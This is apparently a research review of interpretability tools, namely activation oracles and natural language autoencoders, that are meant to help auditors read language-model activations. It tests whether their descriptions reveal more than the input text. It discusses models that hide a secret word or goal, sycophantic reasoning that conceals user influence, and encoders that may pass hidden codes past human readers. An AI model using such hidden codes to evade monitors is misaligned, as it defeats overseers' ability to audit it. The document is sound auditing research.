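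The size of that lead is uncertain because the model that answered the final questions also graded the answers and supplied the training reward, so the inverter may have learned to suit that particular model. All the questions were about the passage itself, so the result shows that explicit inversion can recover the context's content from one activation better than an oracle trained to answer questions directly, but it provides no evidence about privileged information.

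These experiments show that activations contain enough text to answer most of the questions, but not that LatentQA or Patchscopes recovers the text first, since a verbalizer could get the same answers in another way.

### What a tie with the text reader shows

As with Alice's country, the verbalizer may get the correct answer for the New Zealand coin, "dollar", from the target model's activations or from its own knowledge. A text reader with the same knowledge will also answer "dollar".

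Because the models have the same parameters, the text reader already has whatever information the target model has about New Zealand. A verbalizer that perfectly described what the target model had retrieved could therefore only tie with the text reader. Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the shared parameters, writing that verbalizers should have outperformed the text reader if they were using privileged knowledge. The tie shows that this benchmark can't detect privileged information, and leaves open whether the descriptions contain any.

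Their main conclusion, that feature extraction is a poor way to evaluate verbalizers, needs only this weaker inference. A benchmark that a text reader can solve is a poor test of a verbalizer, however the verbalizer works. Their stronger claim, that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the target's, rests on PersonaQA, a separate experiment with invented people.

Two readers with equal averages may also get different questions right. If each answers 64% correctly, both could be right on anywhere from 28% to 64% of the questions, and at least one could be right on anywhere from 64% to 100%. The conditional comparison described earlier would narrow these ranges, but Li and colleagues scored each method separately, so their averages can't show how much the descriptions would add for someone who already has the text.

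A defender of Patchscopes could also object that the comparison is unfair because Patchscopes gets a single activation vector, while the text reader sees every word. Results from Zhao and colleagues give an idea of how much this lowers performance. They had a judge score how well each method identified the intent of harmful requests. Their best inverter scored 0.77 from one activation, compared with 0.99 for a reader of the original request and 0.07 for a reader given neither. On one-sentence clinical summaries, the same inverter recovered the key medical finding 12% of the time, while a reader of the original always found it.

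The objection is right that the gap between 0.38 and 0.64 doesn't measure how well Patchscopes translates what is in the last activation. Much of the gap may come from words that the activation no longer contains or that are hard to extract from it. For learning what a particular position holds, any score above that of a reader with no input is informative, even if it is far below the text reader's.

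But the objection does not make the description useful to an auditor who has the text. The auditor wants to know what the description adds, however hard it was to produce. The objection is also a weak defense of LatentQA. LatentQA receives activations from every position, and the inverter could turn those back into nearly the whole fragment.

### Text inversion in tests of activation oracles

Activation oracles are especially open to text inversion, because the task of predicting nearby tokens supplies most of their training examples.

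Suppose a model solving a geometry problem has just written "so the angle is 40 degrees" and is about to correct itself. Asked about doubt, an oracle answers that the model doubts its value for the angle. The oracle could produce this correct answer by detecting the doubt in the activations, or by recovering only the word "angle" and combining it with the mention of doubt in the question.

An oracle can recover text beyond the tokens whose activations it receives. Attention carries information forward, so the activations at "40 degrees" may reveal something about the start of the problem. An oracle that outperforms a reader who sees only "40 degrees" has gone beyond local token content, but it may still be reporting context content. Ruling that out requires giving the reader the whole text. Karvonen and colleagues address the problem by instead testing their oracles on facts that developers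 trained into a model and that appear nowhere in the input.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven evaluations, and tried to make it robust to text inversion. In its most direct check, which resembles the matched-token swap, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and a good oracle should give meaningfully different answers. As with the swap, those differences can't come from the tokens themselves, but they could still come from the earlier text.

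Other AObench tasks involve predicting things the target model has not yet written. One is to predict which answer the model would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning and made it choose. Another is to predict whether the model is about to abandon its current line of reasoning (backtrack). Recovering the text is not enough to answer these questions, although a capable reader of the reasoning so far could often guess the answers.

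Bauer and colleagues built new training data on the same principle. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's written reasoning into two parts. Sonnet then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations from the first part. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the overall AObench score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. The score reached 0.435 when the researchers also trained on text that the target model itself had written, used several layers at once and injected the activations more strongly.

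The answers also became more specific, and the chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Stronger injection alone raised a combined measure of avoiding made-up claims from 79% to 85%. These changes at least improve usability, but they don't measure privileged information, because the AObench total combines tasks that exclude text inversion to different degrees. The benefit of using several layers is also uncertain. The full paper reports an improvement of about 0.05 from using five adjacent layers, while the conference abstract by Bauer and colleagues reports no substantial improvement on the evaluations from multi-layer oracles.

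One of their tests includes a reader with the full text. They asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and had a judge score the answers out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 with only the last activation. It matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text when it had activations from about 20 tokens, and beat it with 50, scoring 2.10. This is one of the few cases where an oracle beat a reader of the whole context. It is still weak evidence for privileged information, because the oracle had special training and the text reader did not, and 2.10 is a low score.

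A fairer baseline would get the same training but take text as input. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project. The text-only model started from the same weights as the target model, so it could in principle compute the same activations while reading. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the run to treat the result as strong evidence. If the result held on all tasks, they argue, oracles would be no better than text readers for monitoring a model. Researchers could still use oracles to check whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, or to audit a different model.

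### Where oracles fail without nearby text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports three tests designed so that recovering nearby text would not help. The researchers used publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three:

- **Arithmetic.** The target model received a problem, and the oracle had to predict its answer before the model had written any of it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
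- **Sycophancy.** The target model changed its answer to suit a preference the user had expressed, then wrote a justification that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning without such influence.
- **Missing information.** A logic puzzle lacked a fact needed to solve it. The oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

Someone with the full transcript can get all three answers by doing the arithmetic, seeing the user's preference in the prompt, and noticing that the puzzle is incomplete. So the tests exclude help from the nearby text but not from the whole context. This makes the failures more serious, because the oracles missed even information available in the full context. It also means that a future oracle could pass all three tests without revealing anything a reader couldn't get from the transcript.

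Two problems limit what can be concluded from the failures. First, the target model may not have represented the answer. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the missing-information test for AObench, describe its puzzles as ones where the model does not recognise the gap, and an oracle can't report confusion that the model doesn't represent. Second, the scoring can hide a signal. On a version of the sycophancy test, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle answered "No" to almost everything, which gave it an accuracy of 0.50. When they instead compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", the area under the ROC curve was 0.83, so the oracle did distinguish the two kinds of reasoning. The sycophancy result is therefore better evidence about the oracle's yes-or-no answers than about what it can extract.

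The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack. To find out where the correct answers came from, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle received the same. If the oracle had identified the reason, its answer should have changed to match. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the correct answers mostly restated keywords from near those tokens, so the oracle used some information from beyond the tokens it was given, but only from the text beside them.

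Even when nearby text offers no help, the oracle may answer from its own knowledge. The same researchers asked oracles what Chinese models were withholding about politically censored topics. The oracles had learned the same facts in pretraining, and they still revealed censored information without any activations, sometimes more readily than with them. An answer that stays the same without the activations is not evidence about the target model's state.

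This run without activations and the text baseline catch different errors. Removing the activations shows what the oracle can answer from its training or guess from the question. Giving a reader the text shows what anyone could infer from the input. An oracle that recovers the input text from the activations passes the first check, because it needs the activations to do so. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends controls for this text inversion and a run without activations as standard checks. The oracles did show some signal on narrower tasks, including picking from a list the reason a model backtracked and detecting that researchers had slightly altered a model's activations.

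### Baselines from position and chat structure

The position and chat-structure baselines that Torrielli and colleagues used estimate whether a judge will find the description at a position relevant to a given threat. They do not predict a text reader's answers or the description's content.

Chat structure predicted relevance well. Across fourteen combinations of dataset and model, its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.94. In twelve, it beat the best of thirteen signals computed from the target model, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token or the size of the activation. Position in the transcript alone did much worse, ranging from 0.47 to 0.73.

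A predictor that knows only the layout of a chat can often find the positions that produce relevant descriptions. So if descriptions mention a threat mostly just before the model's reply, that doesn't necessarily show when the model starts thinking about the threat. Such a predictor can also let auditors describe fewer positions. On three of the four datasets, describing only the 5% of positions that the structure baseline ranked highest found at least one relevant description at least 96% as often as describing every position. On one of those three, random positions did just as well, because most of that dataset's descriptions were relevant anyway.

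But predicting where a relevant description will appear is different from predicting its content, as one of the datasets shows. Torrielli and colleagues used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. Each of four base models had three versions, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The structure baseline predicted which positions would yield a relevant description, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.83 and 0.90. In this dataset, a relevant description was nearly always one that named the secret word.

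But the three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words. The descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The chat structure and the recovered prompt could not explain that difference, because both were identical for all three versions.

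## What reconstruction scores show

The descriptions that named each version's secret word came from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which learn differently from activation oracles. For most of its training, an NLA is rewarded only for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, and it receives no questions or answers worked out from a text. Descriptions that earn this reward must contain information about the activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well the reconstructor rebuilds it. But the text determines the activation, so the reconstructor may be able to rebuild it from the right piece of text alone.

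### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, working at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with a placeholder, which the researchers replace with the activation $h$ multiplied by a constant, and it writes a description $z$. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns its vector at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h$. The two models learn together to minimise the average squared error,

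$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation over the corpus. An FVE of 0.7 therefore means that the remaining error is 30% of what someone would get by guessing the mean every time. The researchers scale all activations to length 1, so only their direction matters. If the reconstruction also has length 1 and lies at an angle $\theta$ from the original, the squared error is $2(1-\cos\theta)$.

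An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when given these activations, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short account of each. The verbalizer learned to produce that account from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

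The instructions to Claude affect what the descriptions later contain. Claude must list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, and the last feature must describe the very end of the text. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off in "Annals of the Jos", Claude explains in the final item that the dynasty's name has to be completed. Claude never sees an activation, so everything in these accounts is context content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

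Reinforcement learning then takes over, and each step has four parts:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations from a corpus that consists mostly of ordinary pretraining text.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of them (for the open-model NLAs, a group of several for each activation).
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. The smaller the error, the higher the verbalizer's reward.
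4. The verbalizer shifts towards the descriptions that earned more, and the reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression towards the original activations.

The reconstruction error does not measure whether a description is true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start and a KL penalty with keeping the descriptions in intelligible English. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's choice of words drifts from that of a reference model. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed the recipe on Qwen3-8B, with the run's starting checkpoint as the reference and a penalty weight of 0.01.

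FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method called cycle-consistent activation oracles. The name comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should come out roughly unchanged. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, his method also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, begins with supervised training, and then uses reinforcement learning on reconstruction under a KL penalty. They also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with a 2023 proposal for a similar design.

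### Why quoting the text would score well

The reconstructor is a copy of the part of the target model that produced the activation. If the description were the complete input text, the reconstructor could process it much as the target model did and produce nearly the same vector. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the reconstructor reads the description inside its own prompt, so its internal state differs from the one it has to rebuild. The learned map and further training can correct much of that difference. A perfect quotation would then score very high without giving an auditor any new information.

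Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought this failure might occur, and it partly did, since descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences. They give two reasons why descriptions are not mostly quotation. First, a description has fewer than 500 tokens and training includes activations from longer contexts, so the verbalizer cannot quote everything. Second, they suggest that in so little space, an account of the model's internal processing may help the reconstructor more than a quotation. They add that stronger optimisation could still produce the failure.

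The length limit prevents a verbalizer from quoting the entire context, but if the last dozen words determine most of the activation, quoting only those words will get most of the reward. The suggestion about internal processing is a conjecture, and testing it requires measuring how well a reconstructor does with a short piece of text and no description.

Bazzani and Mossing ran such a content baseline by training a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. They compared this with their own NLA, whose verbalizer receives the activations of 12 consecutive positions and whose reconstructor rebuilds the last of them. That NLA reached about 0.8. On average, its descriptions shared 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA, which reads a single position.

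So 12 tokens of raw text achieve four fifths of the score of a full NLA on the same target model. They also reach the lower part of the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, though the comparison is loose because FVE depends on the target model, layer and corpus. An FVE of 0.64 is evidently not, by itself, evidence that a description contains anything beyond the nearby text.

The remaining 0.16 may come from earlier parts of the context, from conclusions the target model has drawn, or from the reconstructor working better on descriptions than on fragments. The baseline also doesn't show that the NLA's first 0.64 came from quoting, since a description in different words could explain the same variance. The multi-position NLA is also the most prone to quoting, so the baseline might account for a different share of the standard NLA's score, whose quotations are much shorter. Bazzani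 and Mossing note that long quotations could pass information to the reconstructor in a form that a reader can't use, but they judge from their other evaluations that this is not currently a major problem.

A more informative test would follow the conditional comparison used for probes. One reconstructor would read the last 12 tokens, another would read the same tokens and the description, and the difference in FVE would measure what the description adds. If the first reconstructor read the full context instead, the difference could vanish, because the full text and the target model's weights are together enough for an FVE of 1. Reconstruction can therefore show that a description goes beyond a window of text, but it can show that the description goes beyond the whole text only if the reconstructor lacks something that is in the target model's weights.

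### Different starting points, similar scores

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude would write about a text, so researchers have asked how much of the finished NLA comes from Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tests this by altering Claude's accounts and keeping the rest of the training the same. The target model was Qwen2.5-7B. The control, an NLA with the usual warm start, reached an FVE of 0.70, a little below the 0.75 that Anthropic obtained with five times as many documents.

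In the simplest experiment, the researchers ended every one of Claude's accounts with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with the same sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it from all descriptions in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the run. The researchers explain that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same doesn't help the reconstructor work out which activation to rebuild. Using those tokens for words that vary with the activation brings a higher reward.

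They next asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the content of its accounts, for example through comparisons with the city's merchant networks. This was only slightly harder to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. At the end there were 2 mentions in 1,000 descriptions. Neither was admiring, and the example given is about Carthage College. Reconstruction training therefore does remove material unrelated to the activation, which counts in its favour.

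Reinforcement learning does much less to remove false material. For a third NLA, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features of a text and then state something related but untrue. A reconstructor that read these accounts reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for Claude's honest accounts. Yet after reinforcement learning the NLA scored 0.68, almost level with the control. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 0.7% of the claims in this NLA's descriptions plausible, compared with 7.6% in the control's. The control's share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

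A quick follow-up tested quotation in the same way. The verbalizer's first task was to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the text. A reconstructor given exactly those tokens scored 0.81, higher than any finished NLA in these experiments. But the verbalizer reproduced them poorly, and the two together scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a newly trained baseline. Reinforcement learning raised their score to 0.67, which the researcher could not distinguish from the baseline's.

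| What the verbalizer first learned to write | FVE when the reconstructor reads that text itself | FVE of the NLA after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest account | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Claude's false account | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| The last 64 tokens | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The three NLAs write very different text. The one that learned to quote imitates the passage. Given a text about a paleo diet, it wrote a loose paragraph on low-carbohydrate recipes that broke off at "macaron", where the original did. Given a passage of Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote about friendship instead, in a similar antique style, and ended with the passage's last few words.

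These figures show that NLAs with almost the same FVE can differ about tenfold in the share of plausible claims and can write completely different kinds of text, so the score alone can't tell a reader which kind of description produced it. They don't show that quotation is as good a strategy as description. The NLA in the last row had largely failed at quoting, and it scored 0.67 with loose imitations that usually had the right ending. The follow-up was also a single run that its author called quick, so the gap of 0.03 could be chance. All the runs used one small model.

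*How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers two explanations for why the mostly false descriptions scored high. One is that a few true details are enough. Claude nearly always named the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textiles, it invented a medieval origin in Portuguese fishing villages and a list of materials that included glue, but it correctly reported that the text ended in "wheat". The finished NLAs did the same. For a text about strength training that broke off at "exer", the NLA with the false start described a nonexistent book but got "exer" right.

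The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. If Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood for texts about crafts and another for texts about law, the reconstructor can learn which falsehood goes with which kind of text. For example, if the descriptions always placed Latin American crafts in Portugal, the reconstructor could still infer the subject from them.

### Tests for hidden codes

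A false statement that reliably identifies the subject is a kind of code, and a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could develop stranger ones. The verbalizer might signal something about the activation by ordering its points a certain way or preferring certain synonyms. The reconstructor would learn to use the signal, while a human reader would see only ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE rose.

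To look for codes in the finished NLAs, they shuffled the descriptions' bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French, then measured how much worse the reconstructor did. These changes preserve the meaning but should sharply lower a score that depends on exact wording or order. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

Two other alterations did lower FVE substantially. In one, a model rewrote the description to be coherent by removing contradictory claims. In the other, it condensed the description to two or three sentences. These losses may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count this as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. That is reasonable, though it is a little uncomfortable that contradictory claims should help the reconstructor, since they cannot all be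 true of the text. Perhaps several incompatible guesses together narrow down the subject better than any one of them.

The paraphrase, shuffling and translation tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but not against one in the claims, because a false claim about Portuguese fishing villages keeps its meaning through all three. So does a plain restatement of the text. "The final word is wheat" identifies the token just as well in French. A reconstructor that passes these tests is therefore using the overt meaning of the description, but that meaning may be only local token content.

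### Which parts of a description do the work

Nearly all descriptions from the released open-model NLAs follow the three-paragraph pattern from the warm start. The first paragraph describes the kind of document, the second quotes or paraphrases the text around the position, and the third describes the final token and what may follow it. This makes it easy to remove one part and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

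One such test removed paragraphs from descriptions that the NLA for Gemma 3 12B produced for 20,000 random positions in ordinary text and 20,000 in chats. Removing the first two paragraphs did little harm, but removing the third caused a much larger error. Replacing a paragraph with one from another randomly chosen description was consistently worse than removing it, so reconstruction depends on a paragraph's content, not just its presence. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a related result from the project behind the Carthage experiments. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of Claude's accounts still reached 0.67, after 540 iterations compared with 780 for the control.

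Length penalties support the same conclusion. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B that lost some reward for every token they wrote. A weak penalty shortened the descriptions by 28% and left FVE almost unchanged (it rose by 0.007). A penalty twice as strong shortened them by about 40% and lowered FVE by 0.015. Some of the shortening came from terser phrasing, so these figures don't measure how much of the content was useless. The strongest penalty is more informative because it left only a few words that repeated the end of the input, or just the final token, and occasionally nothing.

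But the third paragraph does more than restate the token. In the strength-training example, the control NLA's final paragraph quotes "exer" and then predicts that "exercise routine" will follow. If the target model is about to write that, the prediction may be functional information. Removing the whole paragraph removes both the token and the prediction, so the test doesn't show which loss affected reconstruction more. Deleting only thequoted token, or only the prediction, would separate their effects.

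The kinds of token that NLAs reconstruct well provide some indirect evidence on this. In the Gemma test, NLAs reconstructed activations well at full words and poorly at spaces and punctuation marks. This is probably because a word such as "rhythmic" already determines much of what the activation contains, whereas a space can occur in any text, so the activation there depends on the context. If so, a high average FVE comes disproportionately from positions where the token alone is nearly enough to reconstruct the activation. The positions of most interest for auditing can be ones where the token reveals little, such as the line break whose description mentioned the rabbit rhyme.

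### When a constant vector does better

FVE compares the reconstruction with the mean activation over a broad corpus. This baseline is easy to beat because texts in such a corpus differ in subject, language and style, so a description that only names the subject already does much better than the mean. An auditor often needs to distinguish between situations that are much more alike.

Competition mathematics provides such a case. Researchers gave the target models behind three released NLAs about 900 school-competition problems and had them answer immediately, without written working. They took the activation at the last position before the answer. The prompts share the same format and final tokens, so they differ only in the problem. For comparison, the researchers used one constant vector, the average of the activations over those problems, rescaled to length 1.

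The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the constant, a single vector that ignores the problem. Qwen could solve 39 of the easiest 123 problems, and even on those, only 10 reconstructions were closer to the true activation than the constant was. An NLA that scores around 0.7 on general text can therefore score below zero on a narrow set of positions.

Part of this failure has a simple cause. The reconstructions for these problems were all off in roughly the same direction, as if someone had set every clock in a house ten minutes fast. To remove the shared error, the researchers subtracted the average reconstruction from each reconstruction, added the average true activation, and rescaled the result:

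$$\hat h_i' = \frac{\hat h_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat h) + \operatorname{mean}(h)}{\lVert \hat h_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat h) + \operatorname{mean}(h) \rVert}.$$

With this correction, more than three quarters of the reconstructions for the easiest 123 problems beat the constant. The descriptions differed between problems in ways that helped the reconstructor, but the shared error had hidden this. The correction also worked when the researchers estimated the averages from only half of the problems, so its success wasn't due to overfitting.

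Even with the correction, the reconstructions hardly reflected the change when the researchers altered the key number in a problem and kept the rest of the wording. The NLA captured the kind of problem the model was working on but largely missed the number that determines the answer. These are open NLAs for fairly small models, and Qwen may not have done much with the number by the layer studied. Still, the result shows that an average over a diverse corpus can hide an NLA's failure to capture most of a distinction that matters.

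### What a small gain can contain

FVE measures how much of the variation among activations in a particular corpus a reconstructor can recover from the descriptions. It weights each part of an activation by how much that part varies, regardless of whether a reader already knows it or the target model uses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the variance at a set of positions comes from the token and the wording just before it, 25% from the subject and genre, 4% from miscellaneous detail and 1% from a plan for the next line. If these parts are independent, a description that conveys only the first two, and does so perfectly, has an FVE of 0.95. Adding the plan raises this to 0.96, while adding half of the miscellaneous detail instead raises it to 0.97. An auditor would much prefer the plan, but the detail earns more reward, and a length limit may not leave room for both. *NLA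 explanations can be shortened without harming* raises the same concern about a model's awareness that it is being tested, which may occupy only a small part of the activation.

A small part of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's behaviour. Squared error weights all directions in the activation equally, but the target model's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. They may ignore a large component and amplify a small one enough to determine the next word. A gain of 0.01 could therefore reflect all of the functional information in a description, while a gain of 0.1 could reflect none.

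Measurements of individual edits suggest that these gains are small in practice. Denamganaï found that changing one token in a description moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. For vectors of length 1, a 22-degree gap is a squared error of about 0.146. If the edit moves the reconstruction at right angles to that error, as an unrelated edit nearly would in a space of thousands of dimensions, it adds about 0.0008 to the squared error, or half of one percent. For an NLA with an FVE of 0.7, that is a loss of less than 0.002, far smaller than the 0.03 that nobody could explain in the quotation run. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in one place may be an edit of this size. Differences between reconstructions can still affect the target model. The steering experiment on the couplet used such a difference, produced by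 several replacements of this kind and scaled to a chosen strength.

Changes to the target model can be equally hard to see in the score. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned descendants of it, with little loss of FVE. Auditors therefore need not train a new NLA for each version. But the result also suggests that whatever the fine-tuning added, such as a secret word or a concealed goal, accounts for little of the variance, so a good score on the fine-tuned model does not show that the descriptions mention it.

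FVE is still useful within a single training run, where a rise generally comes with more informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and performance improved on all five as FVE increased, though for Opus 4.6 the gain on one task was only from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model with the full input would probably do well on every task, so the gains concern information available in the context. The relation does not hold between models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but the best results on four of the five tasks, which may reflect differences between the target models more than between the NLAs.

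Even within a single training run, better reconstruction doesn't always come with better results on other evaluations. Bazzani and Mossing saw all their evaluations improve over the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores declined on two evaluations, one on mathematical methods and one on the period in which a text was written. They suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more. This is the same trade-off as the one between plan and detail in the invented example. Training an NLA for longer can therefore make it less useful to an auditor.

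A score closer to the question would compare positions that share the same token and format, as the mathematics test did. Within each such group $g$, let $\bar h_g$ be the mean activation and $\bar r_g$ the mean reconstruction. The score would be

$$\text{FVE}_{g} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (h - \bar h_g) - (\hat h - \bar r_g) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h_g \rVert^2}.$$

As in the shuffle among positions with the same token, naming the token does not raise this score, and a shared bias does not lower it. A clearly positive score would mean that the descriptions capture differences in the earlier text or in what the model has computed from it. It would not show whether a particular claim in a description is true, since a false claim can help the reconstructor if it reliably occurs with the right activation.

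## Telling a true description from a false one

A description can contain enough information to pick its activation out of a thousand others and still be wrong about it. Suppose an auditor has activations from 40 conversations, and only one user is asking about the law. The description "a question about copyright compliance" is enough to find that conversation, even if the user was actually asking about trademarks. Denamganaï calls this matching identification. Discrimination is harder because it requires telling which of two similar claims about the same activation, such as "trademark" and "copyright", is true.

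Identifying the right item among 40 takes only $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits, and among 1,000 it takes about 10. The topic, language and format of a conversation can easily supply that much, so a short summary of the text is enough. Denamganaï reports that descriptions from Chalnev's verbalizer retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good, and linear probes classified the same activations better than his verbalizer did. Denamganaï also cites Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, though this loses roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. We would expect this if much of each description summarizes the prompt.

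### Rivals that differ in one claim

Denamganaï tested identification and discrimination on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. For each conversation, the NLA described one activation near the end. That description then competed with up to eight alternatives, and the NLA's own reconstructor $R$ was the judge. It rebuilt an activation from each candidate description $c$, and the candidate's score was the cosine of the angle between the result and the true activation $h$:

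$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c), h\big).$$

Unlike a human auditor, this judge can compare each candidate with the true activation. It was also trained with the verbalizer, so it can use any private conventions in the wording. Denamganaï therefore treats the judge's success rate as an upper bound on what a human could get from the descriptions.

When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. Denamganaï then had another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write alternatives by changing a set number of claims in the original while keeping its grammar, length and structure. Each of these alternatives kept 96% to 98% of the verbalizer's wording. He counted an alternative as false if the new content did not occur in the conversation. Some edits only replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with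 "advantages", so a judge model checked whether the meaning had changed. It confirmed a change in meaning for 48% of the alternatives with one altered claim, and the main results use only confirmed alternatives.

The original description won 60.2% of comparisons against rivals with one false claim, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error was 6.7 points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with chance. Against rivals with two or four false claims, the original won between 56% and 64%. There may still be a weak signal of truth. Against rivals made by six methods of mechanically swapping a single word, without aiming to make any claim false, the original won between 48.0% and 50.9%. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent false rivals would be harder to reject than these swaps, but they were slightly easier.

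The angles show why the signal is so weak. One original description made nine claims, and its rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Such edits barely affect how far the reconstruction lies from the true activation:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
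| Another conversation's description | 23.86° |

A true description in different words therefore costs far more than a false one in nearly the same words.

The result might have come from the rivals' unfamiliar wording rather than their content, since an outside model wrote the changes. To test this, Denamganaï had that model paraphrase whole descriptions from 60 conversations. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, while shuffling the same words moved it by 15.2%. The reconstructor can evidently handle ordinary English from another writer, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the result. But 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and they can't be identified from their text.

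A more serious problem is that the experiment assumes the original description is true. NLAs make many false claims, and if the altered claim was already false, the judge had to choose between two falsehoods. Let $q$ be the share of altered claims that were true to begin with, and $p$ the judge's success rate on those. If it guesses on the rest, the expected result is

$$0.5 + q\,(p - 0.5).$$

Denamganaï assumes that $q$ is 1. If $q$ were 0.5, a result of 60.2% would imply a success rate of about 70% on the claims that were true. If $q$ were 0.2, it would imply a success rate of practically 100% on those claims. The rewriter left quotations untouched, which probably excluded some of the least reliable claims, but the experiment may still understate how well the reconstructor tells true claims from false ones.

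The test covers one released NLA, with one random seed and one position per conversation. Every claim in the test can be checked against the transcript, so the results give no evidence about what the model plans or intends. Denamganaï has also not yet given the same comparisons to a reader of the transcript. If such a reader scored close to 100%, the NLA would be failing at a task that can be done without access to the model's internals.

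### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description explains it correctly. Their argument is conceptual, and they run no experiments. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about purpose doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction. An experiment that altered the activation and observed the model's output could tell these versions apart.

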